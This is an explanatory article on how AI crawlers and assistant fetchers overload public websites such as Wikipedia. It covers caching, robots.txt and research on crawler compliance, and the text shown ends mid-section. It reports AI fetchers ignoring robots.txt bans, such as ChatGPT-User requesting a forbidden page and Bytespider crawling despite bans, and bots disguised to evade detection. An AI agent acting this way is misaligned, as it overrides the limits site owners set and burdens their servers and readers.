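# How AI Crawlers Overload Public Websites, and Why the Problem Spans the Web

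## What a crawler does and what a website pays to answer it

A web crawler, sometimes called a spider or scraper, is a program that automatically requests web pages, follows the links in them and stores what it receives. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s. The Internet Archive uses them to preserve old pages, and researchers use them to gather data. Companies that build AI systems use them to collect text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write from enormous amounts of text, and the public web is probably the largest supply that anyone can copy for free.

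Since about 2024, crawler traffic has become heavy enough to slow some websites and take others offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has reported problems, as have open-source software projects with far less money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes a drastic increase in automated visits, which most site operators attribute to AI companies. It warns that some operators may eventually close their sites rather than keep handling the traffic.

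### One request, from browser to database

When a reader opens a page, the browser sends the website a short message, called a request, containing the page's address and a line, the User-Agent, with the browser's name and version. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites share, treats each request on its own. In the current standard, *HTTP Semantics*, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke explain that a server need not know the purpose of the program sending a request, and that there need not be a person behind it. Light bulbs and billboards, for example, also send requests. A crawler's request for a page can therefore look exactly like a reader's.

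On a large site, the request first reaches a content delivery network (CDN), a worldwide set of machines between the site and its visitors. Most sites that have a CDN rent it from a company such as Cloudflare. Wikimedia runs its own, and Effie Mouzeli (2026) traced a request through it in the conference talk *Running Wikipedia on Bare Metal*. Wikimedia has two core data centers in the United States and five smaller caching centers around the world. A reader's request goes to a nearby center, where one program decrypts it and checks that the sender is not sending requests too fast. A second program looks for the page in a cache of recently requested pages held in memory, and a third looks in a cache on disk. If either cache has the page, the center sends it straight back to the reader, which uses only a little bandwidth and processor time. Over 90 percent of Wikimedia's requests go no further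 than these centers.

A request that the cache cannot answer, called a cache miss, goes on to the origin server, the machine that stores or builds the site's pages. For Wikimedia, that server is in a core data center that may be an ocean away. There, a web server program passes the request to one of a limited number of worker processes, which runs MediaWiki, the software that assembles Wikipedia's pages. The worker looks for the pieces it needs first in memory on the same machine, then in a larger memory store that many machines share, and queries the database for anything missing from both. Wikimedia has 270 database servers, which handle about 600,000 queries a second. Images and videos come from a separate storage system. The finished page travels back the way the request came, and the caching center keeps a copy for the next reader.

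A cache miss therefore uses bandwidth twice, first between data centers and then out to the reader. It also occupies a worker process, takes some processor time and, if the memory stores lack the pieces, uses the database. Mouzeli also lists electricity and staff among Wikimedia's costs for automated traffic, because engineers have to respond to alarms, find the latest crawler and block it. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), three members of the Foundation's staff, call this a constant disruption for the team that keeps the sites running.

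A small site may have no CDN and only one machine, which receives the requests, runs the software and holds the database. Suppose it has 20 worker processes, each of which takes half a second to build a page. The site can then build 40 pages a second. If 60 requests arrive each second, the backlog grows by 20 every second. After a minute, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new visitor will wait 30 seconds for a page that takes half a second to build.

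### How crawlers work and what they are for

A crawler starts with a list of addresses. It requests the page at one address, saves whatever its operator wants from it, adds any new addresses linked from the page to the list, and moves on to the next. Because pages change, it also fetches old ones again from time to time. It follows the same steps no matter how much work the site's server does to build each page.

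The operator chooses how many copies of the loop run at once and how long each one pauses between requests. A single loop with a one-second pause collects at most 86,400 pages a day. It needs almost twelve days for a site with a million pages, and by then some of the first pages it collected are out of date. A thousand loops with no pause, each taking half a second per page, would finish the same site in under ten minutes if the server could keep up.

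Operators crawl for different purposes. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post from Cloudflare, which has more than a fifth of web domains behind its network, sort the AI-related traffic into training, search and agents. A training crawler collects material to train AI models. A search crawler builds an index, so that a search engine or an AI assistant can find the page later. The agent category includes the user-triggered fetch, a page request that an AI assistant makes in order to answer one person's question. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, each give these purposes separate names:

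| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | What sets off a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | The operator's crawl |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | The operator's crawl |
| User-triggered fetch | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Someone's question to the assistant |

The distinction matters for load because training crawls increase as AI developers seek more data, while user-triggered fetches increase as more people ask assistants questions.

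These categories overlap in practice. Cloudflare classes Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers as serving both search and training, and OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes where a site allows both, which saves the site a second visit. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for a new system of access rules, cites Cloudflare's figures for June 2026, in which training made up 52 percent of the crawler requests that the company classified and mixed-purpose crawlers more than 36 percent. Chowdhury notes that Cloudflare also sells a remedy for the problem. The figures leave out any crawler that Cloudflare did not recognise as one.

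### What a site can request and what it can enforce

The oldest way to restrain crawlers is robots.txt, a text file in which a site states which pages crawlers may request. It began as a cure for overload. According to Illyes, in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Martijn Koster came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers had been overwhelming his own site. Search engines adopted it, and it remained an informal convention for more than twenty years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, a "proposed standard" in the IETF's terms. A short file might read:

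```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

This closes the whole site to GPTBot and only the search pages to other crawlers. A crawler follows the group of rules that names it, or the group marked with an asterisk if there is none. If two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the longer one. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the text of the standard, also says that a crawler must treat the entire site as closed if a server error prevents it from reading the file.

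Following robots.txt rules is voluntary. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a server will send a forbidden page to any program that requests it unless the site puts up another barrier. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that said ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. Anthropic, by contrast, lets sites block Claude-User. Crawlers have a mixed record of doing what their operators promise.

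Robots.txt began as a cure for overload, but the standard has no way to limit how fast a crawler makes requests. A site can only allow or block a crawler's access to a page. Some crawler operators, including Anthropic, support an extra line, Crawl-delay, which sets a pause between requests. It is not part of the standard, so other crawlers are free to ignore it.

On October 30, 2026, several large AI companies backed a new shared robots.txt signal, `__usage_ai-training`, which lets a site refuse the use of its pages for AI training. Anthropic began recognising it that day. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reported on November 1 that the three companies had promised to honour the signal but had not yet started. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives the timing only as "the coming months". The signal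 may spare sites some visits from crawlers that only gather training data. But it covers how a page is used after it is copied, and a crawler that fetches the page for a search index puts the same load on the server.

The User-Agent is also an unreliable way to identify a crawler, because the sender can put anything there. An operator can send the name of an ordinary browser or of somebody else's crawler. Petrillo and Müller note in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation to an IETF meeting, that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". GPTBot's User-Agent includes the word "GPTBot" and a link to a page about it, and OpenAI publishes the network addresses the crawler uses so that a site can check whether a request really comes from it.

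A server can enforce a rate limit without the client's cooperation. It counts the requests from each client, or the data sent to it, and refuses or delays anything above a ceiling. A reader's comment under Mueller and colleagues' article quotes Wikimedia's limits for media files as two connections at a time and 25 megabits a second. That is ample for almost any ordinary purpose, but at that speed a full copy of the collection, which Mouzeli puts at 874 terabytes without thumbnails, would take nearly nine years.

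Rate limits depend on knowing which requests belong together, which sites usually judge by network address. Residential proxies, which are paid services, defeat this by sending a customer's requests through other people's home internet connections. A thousand requests from one crawler may then arrive from a thousand households, each well under the limit. Mouzeli calls the practice "pretty shady" because it is often unclear whether the householders agreed; some may have joined only by downloading a solitaire game. Some sites respond with a proof-of-work challenge, a small computation that a visitor's browser must finish before the site sends the page. EFF warns that such checks reduce privacy and ease of use for real readers.

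A site can also make crawling unnecessary by offering all its content at once in a file or feed, called a bulk download or dump. Wikimedia has long published dumps of Wikipedia's text, and its policy for crawler operators recommends checking for a dump before sending live requests. Serving one large file strains the servers far less than answering millions of separate page requests. Many operators nevertheless use a generic spider, a crawler with no code for any particular site, which misses the dump and fetches the pages one by one.

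### Load, copyright, lost visitors and attacks

Arguments about AI crawlers often combine several complaints, most prominently copyright. Some companies have responded to crawlers with lawsuits, but Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) observes that this is not practical for open-source projects. Their licences generally permit copying. Wikipedia's do too, provided the copier gives credit, and the Wikimedia Foundation complains that AI companies often fail to. But giving credit would not reduce the load on the servers. As Mueller and colleagues write, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". EFF, which argued in December 2023 that scraping for AI training was lawful, similarly distinguished between what should be illegal and what is merely rude.

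Losing visitors is a separate problem from server load. For decades sites tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them readers, and AI answers weaken that exchange. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025, in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. A server does the same work to build a page whether or not the crawler's operator later sends readers to the site. But a site that relies on advertising or donations may lose income just as its hosting bill rises.

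In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a site with requests to take it offline. A crawler at full speed can have the same effect, and some of the same defences help against both. Mouzeli's slides from an October 2025 conference, for example, list protection from attacks and absorption of ordinary surges among the uses of a CDN. Unlike an attacker, a crawler operator gains nothing when the site goes down, and so has at least some reason to slow down or download a data dump instead, if anyone at the site can work out whom to contact.

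Even apart from those grievances, crawling imposes costs on websites and their readers. A crawler's operator decides how many pages to request, and pays to send the requests and store the results. The site pays to build the pages, and its readers wait longer. Economists call this an external cost, meaning one that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The cost of serving one page is tiny, and the total would hardly matter if it stayed small. How do sites become overloaded when crawling public pages is allowed and each request costs so little?

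## Why a crawler's request costs more than a reader's

Most readers request pages that someone else has just opened, so a cache can serve them with little computing work. A crawler works through the whole site and requests many pages that nobody has opened for days, and most of those requests miss the cache.

Suppose readers send a site 1,000 requests a second and its cache answers 90 percent of them. The origin server builds the other 100 pages. Now a crawler starts requesting 100 pages a second, none of them in the cache. The site's traffic has grown by 10 percent, but the origin server must build twice as many pages.

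### Why a cache works for readers

Popularity on the web is very uneven. *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025) lists Zipf's law among the basic facts about content delivery networks (CDNs). Under this law, the second most popular page gets half as many requests as the most popular one, the third gets a third as many, and so on. On a site with a million pages that followed the law exactly, a cache holding the most popular 1 percent of pages could answer about 68 percent of all requests, and one holding the most popular 10 percent could answer about 84 percent.

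A crawler that fetches each of the million pages once gets hardly any of this benefit. With the cache that holds one page in a hundred, 99 percent of the crawler's requests miss, compared with 32 percent of readers' requests, a ratio of about three to one. With the larger cache, the figures are 90 percent and 16 percent, a ratio of more than five to one. The better a cache works for readers, the more work a crawler's request creates for the server relative to a reader's.

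Readers' own requests fill the cache and keep it current, so nobody has to choose which pages to keep. One of Mouzeli's slides shows the details that a Wikimedia caching center sent with its copy of the article "Reliability of Wikipedia". The copy was about 17 hours old and had already answered 42 requests, but Wikimedia's core data center had built it only once.

News events fit this pattern too, with one complication that Petrillo and Müller describe. When the Vatican announced Pope Leo XIV on May 8, 2025, huge numbers of people opened the same article while editors kept changing it. Each edit makes the stored copy out of date, so the next request has to go to the core data center for a new one. Readers can put a heavy load on the core data center at such times, but because they all request the same article, each new copy serves thousands of them.

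### A three-page cache during a crawl

A full cache has to discard a page whenever it stores a new one. The most common rule is "least recently used", or LRU, under which the cache discards the page that has gone longest without a request. Cloudflare's cache uses LRU.

Suppose a cache has room for three pages, and a site's readers request only pages A, B and C, in the repeating order A, B, A, C. After the first round, all three pages are in the cache and every later request is a hit, so the origin server does no work. A crawler then starts sending one request after each reader's request, always for a page it has not fetched before (P1, P2 and so on). When the crawl begins, the cache holds C, A and B, ordered from most to least recently requested.

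| Request | Sent by | Result | In the cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reader | Hit | A, C, B |
| P1 | Crawler | Miss, B discarded | P1, A, C |
| B | Reader | Miss, C discarded | B, P1, A |
| P2 | Crawler | Miss, A discarded | P2, B, P1 |
| A | Reader | Miss, P1 discarded | A, P2, B |
| P3 | Crawler | Miss, B discarded | P3, A, P2 |
| C | Reader | Miss, P2 discarded | C, P3, A |
| P4 | Crawler | Miss, A discarded | P4, C, P3 |

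The origin server has now built seven pages for eight requests, and three of the seven were for readers. From here on, every request, including those from readers, misses the cache for as long as the crawl lasts. LRU puts each newly fetched page at the front of the list, so P1, which nobody will request again, stays in the cache after B is evicted, even though a reader requests B a moment later.

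Real caches are vastly larger, and a crawler rarely sends as many requests as all the readers together, so the damage is usually partial. The same condition still applies: under LRU, a page stays in a cache with room for a million pages if visitors have requested fewer than a million other pages since the last request for it. Suppose readers take six hours to request a million different pages. Any article with a reader at least every six hours then stays in the cache. A crawler that fetches 500,000 new pages an hour, about 140 a second, requests a million in two hours by itself, so an article now needs a reader at least every two hours. The front page still stays in the cache, but a moderately popular article that somebody opens every three or four hours now has to be fetched from outside the cache each time.

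During a crawl, the origin server has to build the pages the crawler requests and also rebuild pages that the crawler pushed out of the cache when readers ask for them again. An operator who counts the crawler's requests in the server's log will miss the rebuilt pages, because the log records them as ordinary readers' traffic.

Each cache miss by a crawler leaves a fresh copy of the page, but this helps later visitors only if someone in the same region requests the page before the cache discards it. That is unlikely for a rarely read page. Storing everything is also impractical. Mouzeli lists the obstacles, including petabytes of media, several variants of each page, and the work of refreshing copies whenever a page changes.

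The problem is older than the AI boom. *Realistic Traffic Generation for Web Robots*, a 2017 paper on simulating crawler traffic, warned that the wide range of files robots request can hurt a cache's performance. The problem is the same now, but the volume of crawler traffic has grown.

### What Wikimedia measured

The best-known figures on this problem come from an April 2025 Wikimedia article, in which Mueller and colleagues report that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia files had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to programs that copy openly licensed pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million images, videos and other files, to supply AI models.

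For example, when the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which was high but manageable. Many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled the normal rate of network traffic. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic.

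People caused that surge, but crawlers had already used up spare capacity. A connection that can carry 100 units of traffic and normally carries 40 can absorb a surge of 50. If steady crawling raises the normal load to 60, the same surge overloads it. Mueller and colleagues do not give the load on the affected connections with and without crawlers, so the case is good evidence that margins have narrowed but weaker evidence that crawling caused this slowdown. *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), a brochure from Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's German branch, likewise identifies the constant flow of bot requests as the structural problem and notes that Wikipedia copes easily with short spikes.

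While moving some systems, Wikimedia's engineers noticed that only a fraction of their most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that missed the cache and reached the core data centers, came from programs that ran JavaScript the way a browser does. They then found that bots sent at least 65 percent of this traffic, though bots accounted for only about 35 percent of pageviews.

From these shares one can work out how much likelier a bot's pageview is to be expensive. Bots send 65 percent of the expensive traffic with 35 percent of the pageviews, so their rate is 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86 times the average. Humans send the remaining 35 percent of the expensive traffic with 65 percent of the pageviews, a rate of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54 times the average. Dividing one by the other gives

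(0.65 / 0.35) × (65 / 35) ≈ 3.4

A pageview by a bot is thus roughly 3.4 times as likely as a pageview by a human to be expensive.

This assumes that the two shares count the same kind of request, and they probably don't quite. Petrillo and Müller's slides describe the 65 percent as coming from bots "using all available access points", while the 35 percent counts pageviews. Mueller, replying to readers of her article, likewise wrote that the 65 percent adds up bot traffic across all of Wikimedia's projects, and she mentioned scraping of its bug tracker and code review sites. Some of the expensive requests are therefore not pageviews. If 20 of every 100 expensive requests were bot requests of this other kind, bots would be responsible for 45 expensive pageviews and humans for 35, and the ratio would fall to about 2.4.

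The bots' reported share of pageviews may also be too low. heise online, in *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, reported that Wikimedia had counted some bot visits as human because the bots were designed to evade its detection. After updating its detection, the Foundation attributed much of an apparent rise in readers in May and June 2025 to bots. If bots sent 45 percent of pageviews and the 65 percent figure was correct, the ratio would be about 2.3. But "at least 65 percent" is a minimum, and a higher share would raise the ratio. Under all of these assumptions, a bot's pageview is more likely to be expensive than a human's, but 3.4 is a rough figure.

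The shares are also getting old. Petrillo and Müller repeated them later in 2025, and Wikimedia Deutschland's March 2026 brochure still relies on the April 2025 article for its account of server load.

### Experiments with mixed traffic

Wikimedia's numbers describe one network at one time, so they don't show how the same cache would perform with more or fewer crawlers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, a collaboration between ETH Zurich and Cloudflare. They varied the share of AI traffic on a prototype CDN with Wikimedia's architecture and found that even modest amounts made the cache much less efficient. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI assistants' page requests, reports that the miss rate in that experiment doubled when AI traffic was 25 percent of requests and tripled when it was 100 percent.

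The doubling is larger than it may look. Call the miss rate with only human traffic *m*, so that the rate with only AI traffic is 3*m*. If the two kinds of traffic could share a cache without affecting each other, a mix with 25 percent AI requests would miss at a rate of

0.75 × *m* + 0.25 × 3*m* = 1.5*m*

The rate was 2*m*. The extra half would be expected if AI requests were pushing out pages that other visitors wanted, as in the three-page cache. If all the extra misses came from human readers' requests, those requests would miss the cache about 1.7 times as often as before. That is an upper estimate from rounded figures, since some of the extra misses must come from AI requests.

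Measurements from a working network show a smaller effect. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* (April 2026), Wildani and Ahmad compared the hit rate of a single node in Cloudflare's CDN with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare had identified. The hit rate was clearly lower with the crawlers, but Wildani and Ahmad describe their effect as "still relatively limited". The effect is limited even though, by Cloudflare's count, AI bots send its network over 10 billion requests a week, or more than 16,000 a second. About a third of all traffic on the network is automated, though that includes search engines, advertising networks and programs that check whether a site is working.

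This comparison may understate the problem because it covers only crawlers that Cloudflare recognised. Any crawler disguised as a browser stayed in the traffic labelled as free of AI. A small drop in the hit rate can also add a lot of load to the sites behind the cache. If the rate fell from 95 to 92 percent, the share of requests sent on to origin servers would rise from 5 to 8 percent, an increase of 60 percent. Cloudflare also has an enormous network, while a volunteer project may have only one cache on one machine.

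Wildani and Ahmad also modelled an AI agent that searches repeatedly to improve an answer. Each round made the answer more accurate, and typically 70 to 100 percent of the pages it fetched were new. So an agent working for one person can affect the cache somewhat as a crawler does, even though it isn't designed to copy a whole site.

A better rule for discarding pages would prevent some of the damage. One candidate, SIEVE, keeps pages in the order they arrived and marks a page when somebody requests it again. When the cache needs room, a pointer moves from the oldest page toward the newest, removing marks until it reaches an unmarked page, which the cache discards. A page that a crawler fetched only once has no mark, so the cache discards it when the pointer reaches it. Another candidate, S3-FIFO, puts most new pages in a small queue first and moves them to the main queue only if somebody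 requests them again.

Neither rule was a response to AI crawlers. In *FIFO Queues are All You Need for Cache Eviction* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested S3-FIFO on 6,594 recorded streams of requests from 14 datasets, and it had the lowest average miss rate on 10 of the 14. It had up to 72 percent fewer misses than LRU on some streams, according to Harvard's engineering school. Wildani and Ahmad tried both rules on mixed traffic, and their initial experiments indicate that human readers could get the same hit rate with or without AI crawlers.

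That would keep the crawler from pushing readers' pages out of the cache, but the crawler would still request uncached pages, and the origin server would have to build every one. In the example at the start of this section, the server would still have to build the crawler's 100 extra pages a second.

For this reason, the Cloudflare and ETH Zurich researchers expect to need a separate cache layer for AI traffic. An assistant's fetch must be fairly quick because a person is waiting for the answer. A training crawl can wait, so a CDN could serve it from larger, slower storage or queue its requests until the site is less busy. To treat crawlers differently, the CDN has to recognise them, which is easy for GPTBot but hard for a program that uses the name of an ordinary browser.

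### Pages that a site builds on demand

Many pages can't be served from a cache, however large it is. A site has to generate search results when someone asks for them, and it builds a logged-in user's pages for that person alone. SourceHut, which hosts code for software projects, slowed down and became unstable when crawlers went through its repositories, whose pages take a lot of computation to build.

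The Wikidata Query Service is an extreme case. Wikidata is the database of facts behind Wikipedia, and the service lets anyone ask it complicated questions. Two people seldom ask exactly the same question, and one question can make the database search a great many records. On May 7, 2026, when the service's servers in one core data center had fallen behind on updates, Wikimedia's engineers found a group of scrapers putting load on the service. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' record of the problem, notes that rate limits reduced the number of queries that timed out. But the servers kept falling further behind, so the scrapers cannot have been the only cause.

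Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that during a partial outage that month, half of external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. In October the Wikimedia Foundation said that AI agents operated by OpenAI may have contributed. It counted millions of automated requests from them, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the service. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) is equally cautious about the link, and nobody has established how much of the load came from the agents. Wikimedia has about 25 billion pageviews a month, so a few hundred thousand queries would add almost nothing to its load if each took as little work to serve as a cached article.

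Some sites also have an almost endless number of addresses for a crawler to find. A cache files each page under its address. As Mouzeli explains, two addresses that differ only in the settings after the question mark get separate entries, even if the pages are the same. For example, a shop with 400 products, ten on/off filters and five ways to sort the list would have 2¹⁰ × 5 = 5,120 addresses for lists of the same products. A customer will look at a handful of them, but a crawler that follows every link may request them all, and the server has to search the product database for each.

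Calendars have a similar problem, because each month links to the next without end. Version histories grow faster still, because a wiki keeps every saved version of an article and can display the differences between any two. An article with *n* versions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such comparisons, so one with 1,000 versions has 499,500. Hardly anybody will ever want to see most of these, so they are almost never in the cache and the server has to compute each one.

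A cache may also keep separate copies of the same page for different visitors. Mouzeli lists language, compression type and User-Agent among the things that can distinguish the copies. If a site keeps a separate copy for each User-Agent, a crawler that keeps changing its User-Agent can miss the cache even when the page is already stored there.

### Dead links, retries and unchanged files

Wildani and Ahmad report, without giving a figure, that a substantial fraction of the fetches by popular AI crawlers end in a "404 Not Found" error or a redirect, often because the crawler handles addresses badly. A missing page can take nearly as much work to handle as a real one, because on many sites the software has to start up and search the database before it can tell that the page doesn't exist. With a redirect, the crawler has to make two requests to get one page.

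A failed request can also lead to further requests. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on their own web servers, made the servers fail in various ways, and counted the requests that arrived. These were user-triggered fetches, so the results do not show how training crawlers behave. The table gives the number of requests per question, except in the last row, which gives the number of redirects followed.

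| What the server sent | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| "Forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| A redirect loop | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

xAI's fetcher sends several requests at once whether or not anything has gone wrong, with a median of six for each question. OpenAI's sends one and tries again only after a temporary error. That is reasonable when the fault lasts a moment, but an overloaded server also produces temporary errors, and each retry then adds to the load that caused them. Take the small site from the previous section, which can build 40 pages a second and is receiving 60 requests. If the 20 that fail each second all came from a fetcher that sent eight requests in total, they would bring another 140. A server can ask a client to wait before it tries again, but none of the services acted on that.

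The same tests also showed behaviour that reduces load. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all store the pages they fetch and reuse them to answer other people's questions, so one visit to a site can serve many users. They also store failed fetches, which reduces requests to the server but can keep a page out of answers after its owner has fixed the fault.

Crawlers also download files that have not changed since their last visit. Browsers routinely avoid this with a decades-old method that crawlers could also use. The server sends a file with a label, called an ETag, or with the date of its last change. On the next visit, the browser sends the label or date back, and if the file is the same, the server replies with a short "304 Not Modified" message instead of the file. AI crawlers typically do not store pages the way a browser does, Wildani and Ahmad write, and an operator may run many copies of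 a crawler that share nothing, so each one arrives as a new visitor. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams inside a large company may collect the same data without knowing about each other.

Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software projects, had this problem in 2024. According to Wildani and Ahmad's summary, AI crawlers downloaded large files from it hundreds of times a day, and its bandwidth use rose significantly. It temporarily blocked the crawlers, limited how fast any one network address could download, and changed its CDN settings so that the cache would serve more requests.

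Suppose a project offers its manual as a 500-megabyte archive, and crawlers download it 300 times a day. That is 150 gigabytes a day, or 4.5 terabytes a month. At five cents a gigabyte, one unchanged file would cost $225 a month, and twenty such files would cost $4,500. Caching the archive reduces the load on the origin server, but somebody still pays for each download. If the crawlers sent back the label from their first download, each later visit would use less than a kilobyte.

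## Whether AI crawlers follow the rules sites publish

A project that serves the same unchanged file 300 times a day can ask crawlers to stop. Robots.txt is the usual place to ask, and people usually want to know whether an AI company "respects" it. That combines several behaviours that a site's operator has to keep apart:

- whether the crawler reads robots.txt before it requests pages
- whether it stays away from pages that the site bans
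- whether it keeps to a pause that the site requests, for example in a Crawl-delay line
- whether it backs off when the server reports that it is overloaded

A server that cannot keep up can tell a crawler so without using robots.txt. It can answer a request with the status code 503 ("Service Unavailable") or 429 ("Too Many Requests") and add a line called Retry-After, which gives the number of seconds to wait. The HTTP standard does not require the crawler to wait.

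A crawler can read a site's robots.txt, stay off the pages it bans, or keep to the pause it sets between requests, without doing the other two. Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, has read a site's robots.txt and then fetched the banned pages. A program that visits once a day keeps to any likely pause even if it has never read the file. Reading the file doesn't reduce the server's load by itself, and adds one more request. A ban that works removes the crawler's load, and a long pause removes nearly all of it.

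### Stricter rules on a university's websites

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested crawlers by changing the robots.txt file on a working site and watching their own university's web logs. Over 40 days, they followed 130 bots that identified themselves. A baseline version of the file showed how each bot behaved before the new restrictions. One version then asked for 30 seconds between requests, another limited bots to certain paths, and the strictest banned them from the whole site.

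A limit of one page every 30 seconds is severe. A crawler that obeys it collects 2,880 pages a day, so it would need 347 days to cover a site with a million pages. If all 130 bots crawled at that limit, they would together send about four requests a second, roughly a tenth of what the small site in the earlier examples can handle.

Server logs can show whether a bot follows each version of robots.txt. For the version that asks for a pause, one can measure the share of the bot's requests that came at least 30 seconds after its previous one, and for the version that limits paths, the share that went to permitted pages. Under a full ban, a compliant bot should request only robots.txt itself. Some bots would meet a rule even if they ignored it. For example, a bot that sends one request an hour always leaves 30 seconds between requests, so only a change from its earlier behaviour is evidence that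 it follows the rule.

Kim and colleagues found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Compliance also varied with the type of bot, and AI search crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Operators have more incentive to break stricter rules, because obeying a ban means getting no pages from the site, while obeying a pause only slows the crawler and makes no difference if it needs only a few pages.

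An overloaded site therefore has a reason to ask crawlers to slow down, using a Crawl-delay rule, instead of banning them. Suppose ten crawlers each send a site five requests a second. If eight of them obey a 30-second Crawl-delay and two ignore it, the total falls from 50 requests a second to about 10. If the site bans all ten and only five obey, the total falls to 25. However, Crawl-delay is not part of the robots.txt standard, so an operator who promises to follow the standard is still free to ignore it.

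### Test sites that banned every AI crawler

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues reached a result more favourable to the large AI companies. They built two small websites. On one, robots.txt banned all crawlers with a single asterisk rule, and on the other it banned each known AI crawler by name. They then recorded which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

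Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the ban in robots.txt: the crawlers of Amazon, Apple, Meta, Anthropic and Common Crawl (a nonprofit that publishes copies of web pages for anyone to use), and OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider read the file but crawled anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading the file, although nobody on the team had prompted it.

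In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also deliberately sent AI assistants to the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products both read robots.txt and stayed out. Some third-party apps in ChatGPT's store fetch pages through their own crawlers, and the team found 23 such crawlers by trying 5,000 popular apps. One of these crawlers read and obeyed robots.txt, another requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, a third usually skipped it, and the remaining 20 never requested it.

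The two studies disagree about AI search crawlers. OAI-SearchBot obeyed the ban on Liu's sites, but the search crawlers in Kim's study seldom checked robots.txt. Liu's sites, though, had only basic text and images and a few linked pages, so a crawler lost almost nothing by leaving, while the university sites in Kim's study had far more to collect. Liu and colleagues also scored each crawler as either obeying or not, so one that obeys on a quiet site but is careless on a busy one would be scored as obeying.

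A third study, *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025), also tested ChatGPT-User while examining how publishers write rules for AI companies' bots and whether the bots follow them. The researchers set up a server whose robots.txt let ChatGPT-User go anywhere except one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. On March 28, 2025, the server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. OpenAI still promised in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. This is one fetch on one server, but it is hard to explain as anything except a failure to apply the rule.

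Their other evidence is weaker. In May 2024 Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that banned ChatGPT-User, and it got between 36 and 60 percent of the answers right, depending on the site. They concluded that it had visited the sites, but it may have taken the facts from a search engine's copy. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues found that chatbots often return text that a site had sent only to a search engine's crawler. A site that bans an assistant but allows a search engine can therefore still appear in the assistant's answers, though an answer from a stored copy puts no load on the site's server.

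Cui and colleagues also looked for evidence that models had been trained on pages from sites that now ban AI crawlers. They gave each model a sentence from such a site and asked for the next one. Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a close match for 112 of 1,796 sentences and Claude 3 Haiku for 95. But the prompts for these commercial models included the words of the missing sentence, so the models only had to put them in order. The sentences also all dated from before May 10, 2023, almost three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so companies could have copied many of these pages before the owners banned their crawlers by name. Others may have come through Common Crawl, since Cui and colleagues counted 1,583 sites that banned GPTBot completely but did not restrict Common Crawl's crawler at all. The test gives some evidence of how well an opt-out protects a text, but very little of whether a crawler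 disobeyed one.

### What assistants do when a server fails

Chen and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on whether user-triggered fetches follow robots.txt. They put a unique label in the address of every test page so they could tell which company's assistant had sent a request, even if the request carried the name of an ordinary browser.

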